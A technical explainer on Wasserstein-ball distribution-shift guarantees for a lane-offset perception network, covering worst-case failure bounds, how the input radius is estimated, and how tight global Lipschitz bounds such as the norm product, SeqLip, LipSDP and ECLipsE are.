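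*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the inputs of a classifier. If the classifier's scores stay constant within a distance Λ/2 of each training point and the loss can rise by at most M, a W_p radius of ε adds at most M × (2ε/Λ)^p to the mean loss. The distance Λ/2 corresponds to δ.

### Near misses in the test set

Real test sets usually contain a few errors close to the limit, and a single one makes δ small and the simple bound useless. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proves a general formula. Writing d for the distance from a tested error to the unsafe set, the worst-case failure probability is the smallest value, over all u > 0, of

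(ρ/u)^p + average of max(0, 1 − (d/u)^p).

Every choice of u gives a valid bound. A cruder version replaces the average with the share of tested errors that lie within u of the unsafe set. If no tested error is closer than δ to the unsafe set, setting u = δ makes the second term zero and recovers the simple bound.

The worst-case distribution comes from moving the errors closest to the unsafe set, since they need the least movement to become failures. Every error within some distance u of the set moves to its edge, and the rest stay where they are. The distance u is the one at which the Wasserstein distance between the tested and shifted distributions reaches the output radius. The worst-case failure probability therefore equals the tested probability that an error lies in the unsafe set or within u of it.

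For a finite test set, we can find the exact answer without optimisation. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) give the calculation for W_1 in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, and Gao and Kleywegt cover any finite order p. The calculation for N tested errors is as follows.

1. Compute the distance d from each error to the unsafe set, and sort the errors from nearest to farthest.
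2. Set the budget to N × ρ^p.
3. Starting with the nearest error, move each one into the unsafe set and subtract d^p from the budget, until the budget cannot pay for the next error in full.
4. Move whatever fraction of that next error the budget still allows.

The worst-case failure probability is the number of errors in the unsafe set divided by N. This number includes the fraction and any errors that were there from the start.

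For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 tested errors are 0.3 m, eight are 0.6 m and two are 0.9 m, and an error of 1 m is a failure. A W_1 radius of 0.001 m allows the errors to move by a total of 1 m. Moving the two largest to the failure threshold takes 0.1 m each, which leaves 0.8 m, enough to move two of the 0.6 m errors there as well. Four of the 1,000 errors, or 0.4%, therefore become failures. The table compares this test set with one in which all 1,000 errors are 0.3 m. For W_∞, Kuhn and colleagues show that only the tested errors within ρ of the unsafe set count as failures.

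| Order | Output radius | Worst case, all errors 0.3 m | Worst case, ten near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.1 m | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| W_1 | 0.001 m | 0.14% | 0.4% |
| W_2 | 0.1 m | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| W_2 | 0.001 m | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| W_∞ | 0.1 m | 0 | 0.2% |
| W_∞ | 0.001 m | 0 | 0 |

At a W_1 radius of 0.1 m, the ten near misses barely change the bound, because a radius that large can move many ordinary errors too. At 0.001 m they almost triple the bound, and for W_2 they multiply it by about 50. An engineer with a small output radius still needs to look closely at the tail of the test results.

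An experiment in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) shows that a small shift can cause failures by moving mass that lies near a boundary. The safe set was the convex hull of 2,000 points in a disc, and the shift was limited to a Wasserstein distance of 0.0001. Moving the mass closest to the hull's edge to just outside it brought the probability of a new point falling outside to 3.7%, which includes any mass that was already outside.

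*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the greedy calculation to a robot's possible positions, each with its own weight, to find the worst-case probability of a collision. The method needs only the distance from each position to the nearest obstacle, so the obstacles can have any shape. To save time, the planner can first check whether a precomputed region touches an obstacle. This region contains enough of the probability under every distribution in the ball that the planner needs the exact calculation only if the region touches an obstacle. *Learn-To-Propagate* applies the same calculation to its propagated balls.

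The greedy answer is exact for the ball, so any remaining pessimism comes from slack in the ball itself.

### How small the radius has to be

To guarantee a failure probability of at most ε when all tested errors lie at least δ from the unsafe set, we need ρ ≤ δ × ε^(1/p). The table gives this bound on ρ for ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.7 m, and the largest Lipschitz constant that meets it when the input radius is 0.5.

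| Order | Largest output radius | Largest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.00007 m | 0.00014 |
| W_2 | 0.007 m | 0.014 |
| W_∞ | just under 0.7 m | just under 1.4 |

A target of 1 failure in 10,000 frames is not strict, since at 30 frames a second it allows one about every five and a half minutes. A single bad frame need not cause an accident, but failures may come in runs, and a per-frame probability does not measure that.

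With an input radius of 0.5, no perception network that uses its full output range can meet the W_1 or W_2 requirement in the table. The previous section showed that its output radius is at least 0.027 m, so the simple failure bound is at least 3.9% for W_1 and 0.15% for W_2. A tighter global Lipschitz bound cannot help, since these figures already assume the smallest constant possible. The input radius would have to shrink to 0.13 or less for W_2, which is equivalent to brightening every image by half a grey level, and to a hundredth of that for W_1.

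A W_∞ ball makes the target easy to reach, but it requires a much stronger assumption about deployment, because a single blinded frame takes the distribution outside the ball. Orders between 2 and infinity are a compromise. For example, a W_4 ball needs an output radius of 0.07 m, which a network with L = 0.14 would achieve if the images had a W_4 radius of 0.5. That radius is harder to justify than a W_2 radius of 0.5.

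A guarantee is useful if its bound on the mean loss or the failure probability meets the system's requirement, which is a much higher standard than not being vacuous. An output radius of 0.1 m is far from vacuous and may be good enough for a requirement on the average error, but for a W_1 or W_2 ball it is useless for a requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000.

### Predictions and errors

Applying the propagation inequality from the previous section to the network gives a ball around the distribution of its estimates. The errors can shift substantially even when this distribution hardly shifts, because swapping estimates between images can change the errors without changing the distribution.

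Suppose a car is 0.8 m left of the lane centre half the time and 0.8 m right of it the other half, and the network estimates both offsets perfectly. The test set contains the mirror image of every picture. A technician then connects the camera so that it delivers mirror images. The distributions of images and estimates don't change, so both Wasserstein distances are zero. But every estimate now has the wrong sign and is off by 1.6 m.

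*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a similar example for classifiers. A transformation gives the inputs from two domains the same distribution, but each transformed point has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at every point, so lowering its error in one domain raises its error in the other.

The remedy is to put the input ball around the distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its true offset, and to propagate the ball through the error map f(x) − y. If x changes to x′ and y to y′, the error changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|. So if we define the distance between two pairs as ‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|, the Lipschitz constant of the error map is at most max(L, 1).

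In the running example this constant is 1, so an input radius of 0.5 gives an output radius of 0.5 m, and the W_1 failure bound rises from 14% to 71%. The bound rises because a plain sum arbitrarily equates 1 m of true offset with one unit of image distance. Weighting the offset distance by κ = 5, as in the earlier example with labels, reduces the constant to max(L, 1/κ) = 0.2 and the output radius to 0.1 m again.

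With this weighting, a radius of 0.5 allows the true offsets to change by only 0.1 m on average. This limit doesn't affect shifts such as brightening, which change the images but not the offsets. The mirrored camera lies far outside the ball. It raises every error from 0 to 1.6 m, so the pairs must have moved by at least 1.6/0.2 = 8, or 16 times the radius.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same remedy for conformal prediction, a method that builds prediction intervals from the errors, or other scores, on held-out data. It puts an ambiguity set around input–label pairs and propagates it through a Lipschitz score function. Its sets let all the mass move a short distance and a stated share move anywhere, so they are not Wasserstein balls. The Lipschitz constant multiplies the short distance but leaves the share unchanged. If every pair may move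 by 0.5 and 1 in 10,000 may move anywhere, then with the weighted distance all but 1 error in 10,000 grow by at most 0.1 m, and the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. This avoids the trade-off between the orders but requires justifying both the distance and the share instead of a single radius.

Other methods start from the shift in the images alone and make an assumption about the true values. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a Lipschitz loss with a certified Lipschitz bound for the network. It assumes covariate shift, in which the images change but the rule that links them to true values does not. The mirrored camera violates this assumption because it changes the rule. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) drops the assumption by adding a separate term for changes in the rule.

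Even if the rule stays the same, the network's Lipschitz constant L is not enough to bound the change in error, because the true offset can change with the image. If the offset is a function of the image with Lipschitz constant G, the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most L + G. G may be much larger than L, because two images with nearly identical pixels can have clearly different offsets, for example when a faint lane marking is the only clue. A ball over image-offset pairs does not require G, but its radius must cover changes in the true offsets, which engineers cannot determine from unlabelled deployment images. With enough labelled images, an engineer could measure the errors directly.

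## Where the input radius comes from

The input radius has to cover two gaps. A finite set of test images never represents the test conditions perfectly, which causes sampling error even if deployment conditions are identical. Deployment conditions usually differ too, and that difference is the true shift. Let P_N give equal weight to each of N test images, let P be the distribution those images come from, and let Q be the deployment distribution. By the triangle inequality,

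W_p(P_N, Q) ≤ W_p(P_N, P) + W_p(P, Q).

More test images reduce the sampling error, W_p(P_N, P), but not the true shift, W_p(P, Q). For example, taking more pictures at noon does not reduce the shift between noon and dusk. Kuhn and colleagues note that an ambiguity set can shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate. Shrinking the set is only safe if the data come from the distribution of interest.

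### Sampling error in image space

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved an upper bound on the sampling error. If the N images are independent draws from P, the dimension d is greater than 2p, and P has a finite moment of some order above dp/(d − p), then the expected W_p distance between the empirical distribution and P is at most a constant times N^(−1/d).

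Pixel values between 0 and 1 have finite moments of every order, so images always meet the moment condition. Independence is harder to achieve, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes of driving. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the expected distance to some dependent sequences, such as certain Markov chains.

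At the rate N^(−1/d), halving the error takes 2^d times as many images. The images in the running example have 4,096 pixels, so the factor is 2^4096, or about 10^1233. With the explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022), the W_1 bound for these images is about 128/N^(1/4096). With a million images it is still about 128, twice the largest possible distance between two images, so the bound is vacuous.

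For some distributions, a better proof would not give a faster rate. Fournier and Guillin consider the uniform distribution on a cube, divided into about N smaller cubes. With a probability that does not vanish as N grows, half of the small cubes contain no sample, and much of the mass in them is far from every sample. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that a lower bound of this kind applies to every approximating distribution supported on at most N points, so choosing the test images more cleverly or weighting them differently cannot avoid it.

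### Intrinsic dimension

Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Weed and Bach prove that, for distributions with bounded support, the convergence rate depends on an intrinsic dimension. This dimension describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover nearly all the mass grows as the balls shrink. If a road image depended smoothly on only the car's offset, its heading and the brightness, the intrinsic dimension would be 3, and halving the W_1 error would take 8 times as many images.

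Real images are more varied. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with 150,528 pixel values. At those dimensions, halving the error would take between 67 million and 9 trillion times as many images.

Sensor noise affects every pixel, so strictly speaking the images have full dimension again. Weed and Bach show that small noise does little harm at realistic sample sizes. If distances are scaled so that the largest between any two images is 1, and every image lies within ε of a d-dimensional set, the faster rate lasts until the sample size N reaches (3ε)^(−d). The sensor noise in the earlier example moves an image by about 0.128, which makes ε 0.002 after rescaling. With d = 26, the faster rate would last for more than 10^57 images.

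The constant is a bigger problem. It is about 54 in Weed and Bach's result for W_1, so with a million images and d = 26, the bound is 32 times the largest distance between images. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would be 0.59 times that distance, which is 38 in the running example, where the input radius is supposed to be 0.5.

Nearly discrete distributions have a better rate. If all images lie within a distance Δ of one of m fixed scenes, and the largest distance is again scaled to 1, Weed and Bach's W_1 bound is 12√(m/N) for N up to m/(2Δ)². For ten scenes and Δ = 0.002, the bound falls until N = 625,000, where it equals 3.1 in the original units, still six times the assumed radius.

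Using the intrinsic dimension in a guarantee also requires a proven upper bound on the number of balls needed to cover the images at each relevant scale. Estimates from samples do not provide this bound, and they disagree widely. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports dimensions of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, in images of only 784 pixels. It also reports that an earlier maximum-likelihood method severely underestimates the dimension. The ImageNet estimates also come from a maximum-likelihood method.

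### Measuring the sampling error at the output

We can avoid most of this difficulty by applying the triangle inequality after the network instead of before it:

W_p(f#P_N, f#Q) ≤ W_p(f#P_N, f#P) + L × W_p(P, Q).

Running the network on N independent images gives N independent draws from f#P, provided the images played no part in training or selecting the network. The sampling error is now a distance between distributions of a single number, the lateral offset. The propagation inequality applies only to the true shift, so L no longer multiplies the sampling error.

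In one dimension, Fournier and Guillin's bound on the expected W_1 distance shrinks like N^(−1/2) if the outputs have a finite moment of some order above 2, which clipped outputs always do. Here W_1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The share of N outputs that fall below a given offset has a standard error of at most 1/(2√N). In the running example the outputs span 3.5 m, so the expected area is at most 1.75/√N m, or 0.0175 m for 10,000 images. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for cumulative distribution functions gives a bound of 0.057 m that holds with 99% confidence.

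With L = 0.2 and a true shift of 0.5, the output radius is therefore 0.1 + 0.057 = 0.157 m. Passing the image-space sampling bound of 128 through the network would have added 26 m instead of 0.057 m. The same figures apply to the absolute error, which also spans 3.5 m, if the test images have labels and the shift is measured over image–offset pairs with the weighting described earlier.

Higher Wasserstein orders benefit less. Suppose half the outputs are at −1 m and half at 1 m, and a sample of 10,000 contains 5,050 at −1 m. Correcting the sample requires moving 0.5% of the mass by 2 m, so the W_1 distance is 0.01 m, the W_2 distance is 0.14 m and the W_∞ distance is 2 m. In general, the W_2 error in one dimension may shrink only like N^(−1/4), and Fournier's constant gives 0.37 m for 10,000 images. The W_∞ error need not shrink at all, which is a further drawback of W_∞, the order that gave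 the best failure bounds.

For failure probabilities, we do not need to express the sampling error as a distance. The earlier bound was (ρ/u)^p plus the probability, under the ball's centre, of an error within u of the unsafe set. This bound also holds when the centre is the unknown distribution of errors under P. Then ρ covers only the true shift, and we need the test set only to estimate a probability. Suppose an engineer fixes u = 0.7 m in advance, and none of 10,000 absolute errors exceeds 0.3 m. Then, with 99% confidence, the probability of an error within 0.7 m of the 1 m limit is at most 0.05%. For ρ = 0.1 m, the W_1 failure bound is 14.3%, compared with 22.4% if we add the sampling error to ρ.

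*Learn-To-Propagate* uses a similar idea in motion planning. Its planner periodically replaces a ball that has grown through repeated propagation with one learned from samples simulated forward to the same point. The planner solved all five benchmark problems in every trial with this step and solved none of them without it. The method relies on samples from the true starting and noise distributions, so there is no actual distribution shift to account for.

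### The true shift

An engineer can assume a value for the true shift, model it or estimate it. If the value is assumed, the guarantee is conditional on it, and calculating backwards from the requirement is often clearer. If the mean absolute error may rise by at most 0.2 m, and sampling error accounts for 0.057 m of this, the network with L = 0.2 tolerates a W_1 shift of 0.143/0.2 = 0.715. Brightening every pixel by nearly 3 grey levels would produce a shift of this size. The engineer still has to argue that the shift in deployment stays within this limit.

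A model of the shift can supply that argument, because the cost of any coupling is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. If a simulator renders every test scene both at noon and at dusk, the average distance between the paired images bounds W_1 between the two simulated distributions. Each pair contributes a single number to this average, so a few thousand independent pairs usually estimate it well, whatever the dimension of the images. The same method could measure the corruptions that Sobolewski and colleagues applied to their racing car's images.

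The resulting radius may be too large to use. For example, halving the brightness of mid-grey images gives an output radius of 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 m, which is nearly vacuous. The model also covers only the changes built into it. Any difference between simulated and real dusk adds to the shift.

Without pairs, the obvious estimate of the shift is the Wasserstein distance between the test images and a set of deployment images. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) points out that upper bounds on sampling error carry over to this estimate, so its error bound again depends on dimension. As an extreme example, suppose every pixel is independent random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, in both testing and deployment. The true shift is zero, but with a million images in each set, a typical image's closest match is about 25 away, so the estimated shift is about 25. Photographs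 have more structure than noise, but the estimate still mixes the true shift with the distance between different scenes.

An engineer with deployment images could instead run the network on them and compare the outputs directly, which requires no Lipschitz constant.

### Pixel distance and feature distance

Like the striped image in the running example, a more realistic image can move far under a one-pixel shift. An example is a black image with a white lane marking three pixels wide running down it. If the camera mount slips sideways by one pixel, one column of 64 pixels turns white and another turns black, so the image moves by √128, or about 11.3. Brightening every pixel by 45 grey levels would move it about as far. If the slip affects every image, a radius of 0.5 excludes it, while a radius large enough to include it also includes changes unrelated to camera position.

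One alternative is to measure distance between features. Many perception networks consist of an encoder, which reduces an image to a short list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into the output. Ideally, a small camera movement changes the features only a little. If the feature distribution moves by at most r_h in W_p and the head has Lipschitz constant L_h, the output radius is L_h × r_h.

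This guarantee covers only the head. It depends on how far the features move in deployment, and an encoder may respond unpredictably to images unlike those in its training set. To derive r_h from a pixel-space radius, we would have to multiply that radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The product of the encoder's and head's constants is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so the resulting bound is no tighter than one that uses the whole network's constant directly.

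A feature-space radius is also hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the head's first-layer weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes r_h ten times larger and L_h ten times smaller. As with the mirrored camera, the errors can become large while the feature distribution hardly changes, so a guarantee about errors requires a ball of joint distributions over features and true offsets.

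Feature distance is more useful for estimating shift from deployment images because it lowers the dimension. With 16 features, halving the sampling error takes about 65,000 times as many images, which is still impractical but far less than the factor of 2^4096 in 4,096 dimensions. If the only feature is the network's output, a single number, then measuring feature distance amounts to comparing outputs directly.

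### Learned centres and radii

Several recent methods use additional structure or the data themselves to get a smaller radius. *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) splits a random vector into independent groups of components and gives each group its own transport budget. The rate then depends on the dimension of the largest group instead of the whole vector. This could suit sensor noise that is independent across pixels, but not the images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent.

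*Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti, 2026) learns both the centre and the radius of the ambiguity set. The method clusters one set of samples to choose a small number of centre points, each with a surrounding region. A second, independent set gives a confidence interval for the probability of each region. An optimisation program then finds a radius large enough for the ball to contain every distribution consistent with those intervals. The method requires independent samples and a known, bounded support.

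The table gives their W_2 radii for centres with 100 points, at 99.9999% confidence. The comparison radii come from Fournier and Guillin's approach, with the full set of samples as the centre. All data lie in a cube of side 1, so a radius above the cube's diameter is vacuous.

| Dataset | Dimension | Samples | Learned radius | Comparison radius | Diameter of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 0.76 | 2.96 | 3.3 |
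| MiniBooNE | 50 | 125,064 | 0.53 | 11.77 | 7.1 |
| OCTMNIST (medical images) | 784 | 92,477 | 6.92 | 58.87 | 28 |

The improvement is large, and for the two higher-dimensional datasets it replaces a vacuous radius with an informative one. But a radius of 6.92 for images of 784 pixels is equivalent to changing every pixel by 63 grey levels. Adding more centre points does not necessarily reduce the radius, because it makes the regions smaller but leaves fewer samples in each, which widens the confidence intervals. In experiments with 10,000 samples, Figueiredo and colleagues found that the radius first fell and then rose as they added points.

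*Learn-To-Propagate* removes the need for a known support. It draws a box around a preliminary set of samples, learns a ball for the distribution inside the box, and uses further samples to bound the probability of falling outside. It then adds this bound to the failure bound. Its benchmarks have two to six state variables, and it lists high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

The centre can also come from a predictive model. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that any centre can be used if the ball contains the true distribution with the stated probability. Guo calibrates the radius on held-out data with a split-conformal procedure. In the experiments, this calibration could improve reliability but did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

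Such calibration could cover true shift if past shifts were exchangeable with the next one, meaning their order carried no information. The next shift would then be no larger than the largest of 99 past shifts with probability at least 99%. An engineer would still need to measure those 99 shifts or find upper bounds for them, and a move to a new country or a new camera could violate exchangeability.

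Training a network to predict the radius does not by itself give a guarantee. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to set a radius for each day's stock returns. The radius was meant to cover 90% of forecast errors but covered only 75.5% on later data. Even 90% coverage would apply only to individual returns, whereas a Wasserstein guarantee requires the ball to contain their whole distribution.

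## Global Lipschitz bounds and how loose they are

The examples so far assumed a value for L, but for a real network, an engineer has to derive a Lipschitz bound from the weights. The quickest method takes seconds but can overstate L by several orders of magnitude, and the tighter methods become too slow as networks grow.

### The norm-product bound

A layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to each entry. The multiplication stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value, σ_max(W). Adding a bias leaves distances unchanged. The commonest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by 0 and never increases a distance. The stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so a network with k weight matrices satisfies

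L ≤ σ_max(W₁) × σ_max(W₂) × … × σ_max(W_k).

Other activation functions multiply the bound by a factor of their own at each layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists factors of 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU. It also covers residual blocks, which output x + g(x) for an input x and so have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of g. If g had constant 4 in each of eight blocks, the bound would be 5⁸, or about 390,000.

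Computing the spectral norm σ_max of an m by m matrix W exactly takes a number of steps proportional to m³. Power iteration approximates it with less computation. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round strengthens the component along the direction that W stretches most, so the factor by which W stretches the vector approaches σ_max. The error shrinks quickly if the second-largest singular value is well below the largest. For m = 4,096, one round takes about 34 million multiplications, while m³ is about 69 billion.

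Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so if it stops early, the estimate is slightly too small and the product of the layers' estimates may not be a valid Lipschitz bound. A proof requires a method that never underestimates the norm. For convolutional layers, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) points to two such methods, Gram iteration and tensor norm bounds.

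### Why the product is too large

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gives two reasons why the product of the layers' norms exceeds the stretching observed. The direction that one layer stretches most may not be one that the previous layer can produce, and ReLU and max pooling tend to shrink distances.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant L when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and W₂ multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Both have spectral norm 3, so the norm product is 9. But together they multiply each coordinate by 1.5, so L is 1.5, with or without a ReLU between them.

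ReLU can cause slack even when the directions line up perfectly. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x. Its weight matrices are a column and a row, both with entries 1 and −1 and spectral norm √2, so the norm product is 2. Without the ReLUs the output would be 2x and the product would be exact. With them, one of the two units is inactive at every x other than 0, so L is 1. A factor of 2 in each of ten layers would make the product 1,024 times too large.

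In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example, ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x)). Its norm product is a million, but its output is always 0, so L is 0.

The norm product also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 6 and divide its outgoing weights by 6, the network still computes the same function. Doing this to the second unit in the two-matrix example makes W₁ multiply both coordinates by 3 and W₂ multiply both by 0.5. The norm product falls from 9 to 1.5, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling of a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits. Their search reduced the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

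### SeqLip

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L exactly is NP-hard. This is true even of shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Practical methods are therefore designed to compute a tighter upper bound on L than the norm product.

Virmaux and Scaman's own method, SeqLip, multiplies the norm product by a correction factor for each pair of neighbouring layers. As Luo and colleagues present it, the factor is

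√((1 − r − r′) × c² + r + r′ + r × r′).

Here c is the largest possible overlap between the strongest output direction of one layer and the strongest input direction of the next, given that each unit between them may pass on any share of its signal from 0 to 1. The numbers r and r′ are the ratios of the second-largest singular value to the largest in the two matrices. In the two-matrix example, c is 0 and both ratios are 1/6, so the factor is 0.60 and the bound falls from 9 to 5.4.

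For wide layers with random, independent directions, c is close to 1/π. If the ratios are also negligible, SeqLip divides the norm product by about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or by nearly 30,000 for a ten-layer network. Luo and colleagues point out that the directions in real networks are not independent. The improvement also depends on the ratios. If both are 0.1, each pair multiplies the norm product by 0.54 instead of 0.32, and if both are 0.5, the multiplier is above 1, so SeqLip gives no improvement.

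### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats all the layers together. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

The method starts from slope restriction. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δv, its output changes by some amount Δa between 0 and Δv. The unit can shrink a change, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. The same is true of tanh and the sigmoid. We can write this as a quadratic constraint for each unit:

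q = Δa × (Δv − Δa) ≥ 0.

Now take any two network inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δf be the difference between the outputs. LipSDP looks for a number L and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for each unit such that

L² × ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 × (sum of λ × q over all units) ≥ 0.

Every q is at least 0 for an actual pair of inputs, so this inequality implies ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, which makes L a valid Lipschitz bound.

LipSDP makes the condition checkable by requiring it for all values of Δx and the Δa's, including combinations that the network cannot produce. The left-hand side is then a quadratic expression, which is never negative exactly when its coefficient matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For one hidden layer, with the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the coefficient matrix has diagonal blocks L²I and 2T − W₂ᵀW₂, and off-diagonal blocks −W₁ᵀT and its transpose. A deeper network adds a block for each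 layer. The entries are linear in L² and the multipliers, so a solver can find the smallest L² that meets the condition.

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is simple enough to do by hand. Its norm product is 2. The inputs of its two units change by Δx and −Δx, so q₁ = Δa₁(Δx − Δa₁) and q₂ = Δa₂(−Δx − Δa₂). Setting both multipliers to 1 and expanding the brackets gives

(Δx)² − (Δa₁ + Δa₂)² = 2q₁ + 2q₂ + (Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂)².

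Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output never changes by more than the input does. This proves L ≤ 1, and this bound is exact.

The matrix T has to be diagonal. The original version of LipSDP also allowed a full matrix, which combines the changes in different units, but ul Abdeen and colleagues note that later work found counterexamples to it. Such a matrix can assume, for example, that the difference between two units' changes is also slope-restricted, meaning that the difference between their output changes lies between 0 and the difference between their input changes. This assumption fails when the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1 but one unit is active and the other stays inactive. The input changes are equal, but the output changes are 1 and 0, so the resulting "bound" may be too small.

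Syed and Hu show that one choice of multipliers in LipSDP reproduces the norm product, so LipSDP's bound is never looser. The two bounds can be equal. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both are 2, although the Lipschitz constant L is 1, because LipSDP's constraints allow both units to have slope 1 at once.

The matrix inequality leaves out the biases, which determine which units are steep at the same time. Consider the sum of 100 units, tanh(x + b), each with its own bias b. If all the biases are equal, the steep parts coincide and L is 100. If they are 10 apart, at most one unit is steep at any x and L is about 1. Both LipSDP and the norm product give 100 in either case. Kuang and colleagues prove that this kind of looseness can grow in proportion to layer width and compound from layer to layer.

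LipSDP's computation time is a more immediate problem. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time needed to solve the semidefinite program in their training method, which uses a transformed version of the LipSDP condition, grows with the cube of the number of activation units. At that rate, a network with 100,000 units would take about 37 million times as long as one with 300.

### Faster versions of LipSDP

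ECLipsE, published in 2024, replaces the large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. Its variant ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programming by using a formula for the multipliers. Syed and Hu describe the calculation as passing a matrix M from layer to layer.

1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. For each hidden layer, compute G = W M⁻¹ Wᵀ and set the layer's multiplier to λ = 1/σ_max(G).
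3. Replace M by 2λI − λ²G and go on to the next layer.
4. At the output layer, compute G once more. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of σ_max(G).

The number of spectral norms to compute grows only linearly with depth. For |x|, the method gives a bound of √2, or about 1.41, while the norm product gives 2 and the exact Lipschitz constant is 1.

Syed and Hu show that multiplying the formula for λ by any number c between 0 and 2 also gives a valid bound, sometimes a tighter one. For |x|, the bound approaches 1 as c approaches 2, but for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), c = 1 is the best choice. They also derive other formulas for the multipliers, some of which replace the spectral norm with sums of matrix entries and are faster to compute. Since nobody can tell in advance which formula will work best for a given network, they suggest computing several bounds and keeping the smallest.

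The improvements are modest. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.79 and 19.92, and Syed and Hu's best formula lowered them by 3% to 8%. On a random-weight network with 100 layers of 100 units, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The best formula differed between the random and trained networks.

Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE on the MNIST network whose norm product they had rescaled, and obtained a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They report that the difference between rescaling and ECLipsE almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

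*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer approach by allowing different slope limits for each unit, and its computation time again grows linearly with depth. These limits help most when the inputs are confined to a region where some units are always active or always inactive. Kuang and colleagues also mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces some of the remaining slack by adding an exponential-time search to the semidefinite program, which gives up the efficiency that made LipSDP attractive.

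### Measured gaps

L is unknown for most networks, so researchers compare a proven upper bound with a lower estimate, the largest stretch factor they find by sampling.

One common way to sample is to take pairs of images and divide the distance between their outputs by the distance between the images. The other is to compute the network's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, at a single image and take the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the network stretches very small changes to that image.

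*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) used pairs of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zou and colleagues used both methods on the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, but only pairs on GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier from 2014. They measured both networks up to the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Norm product | Largest ratio between pairs | Largest Jacobian norm |
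|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 998 | 27.9 | not measured |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 727 | 19.3 | not measured |
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.0073 | 1.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.048 | not measured |

For the MNIST network, Bose also reports a tighter bound of 407, still 15 times the largest sampled ratio. Computing that bound for the CIFAR-10 network required more resources than were available.

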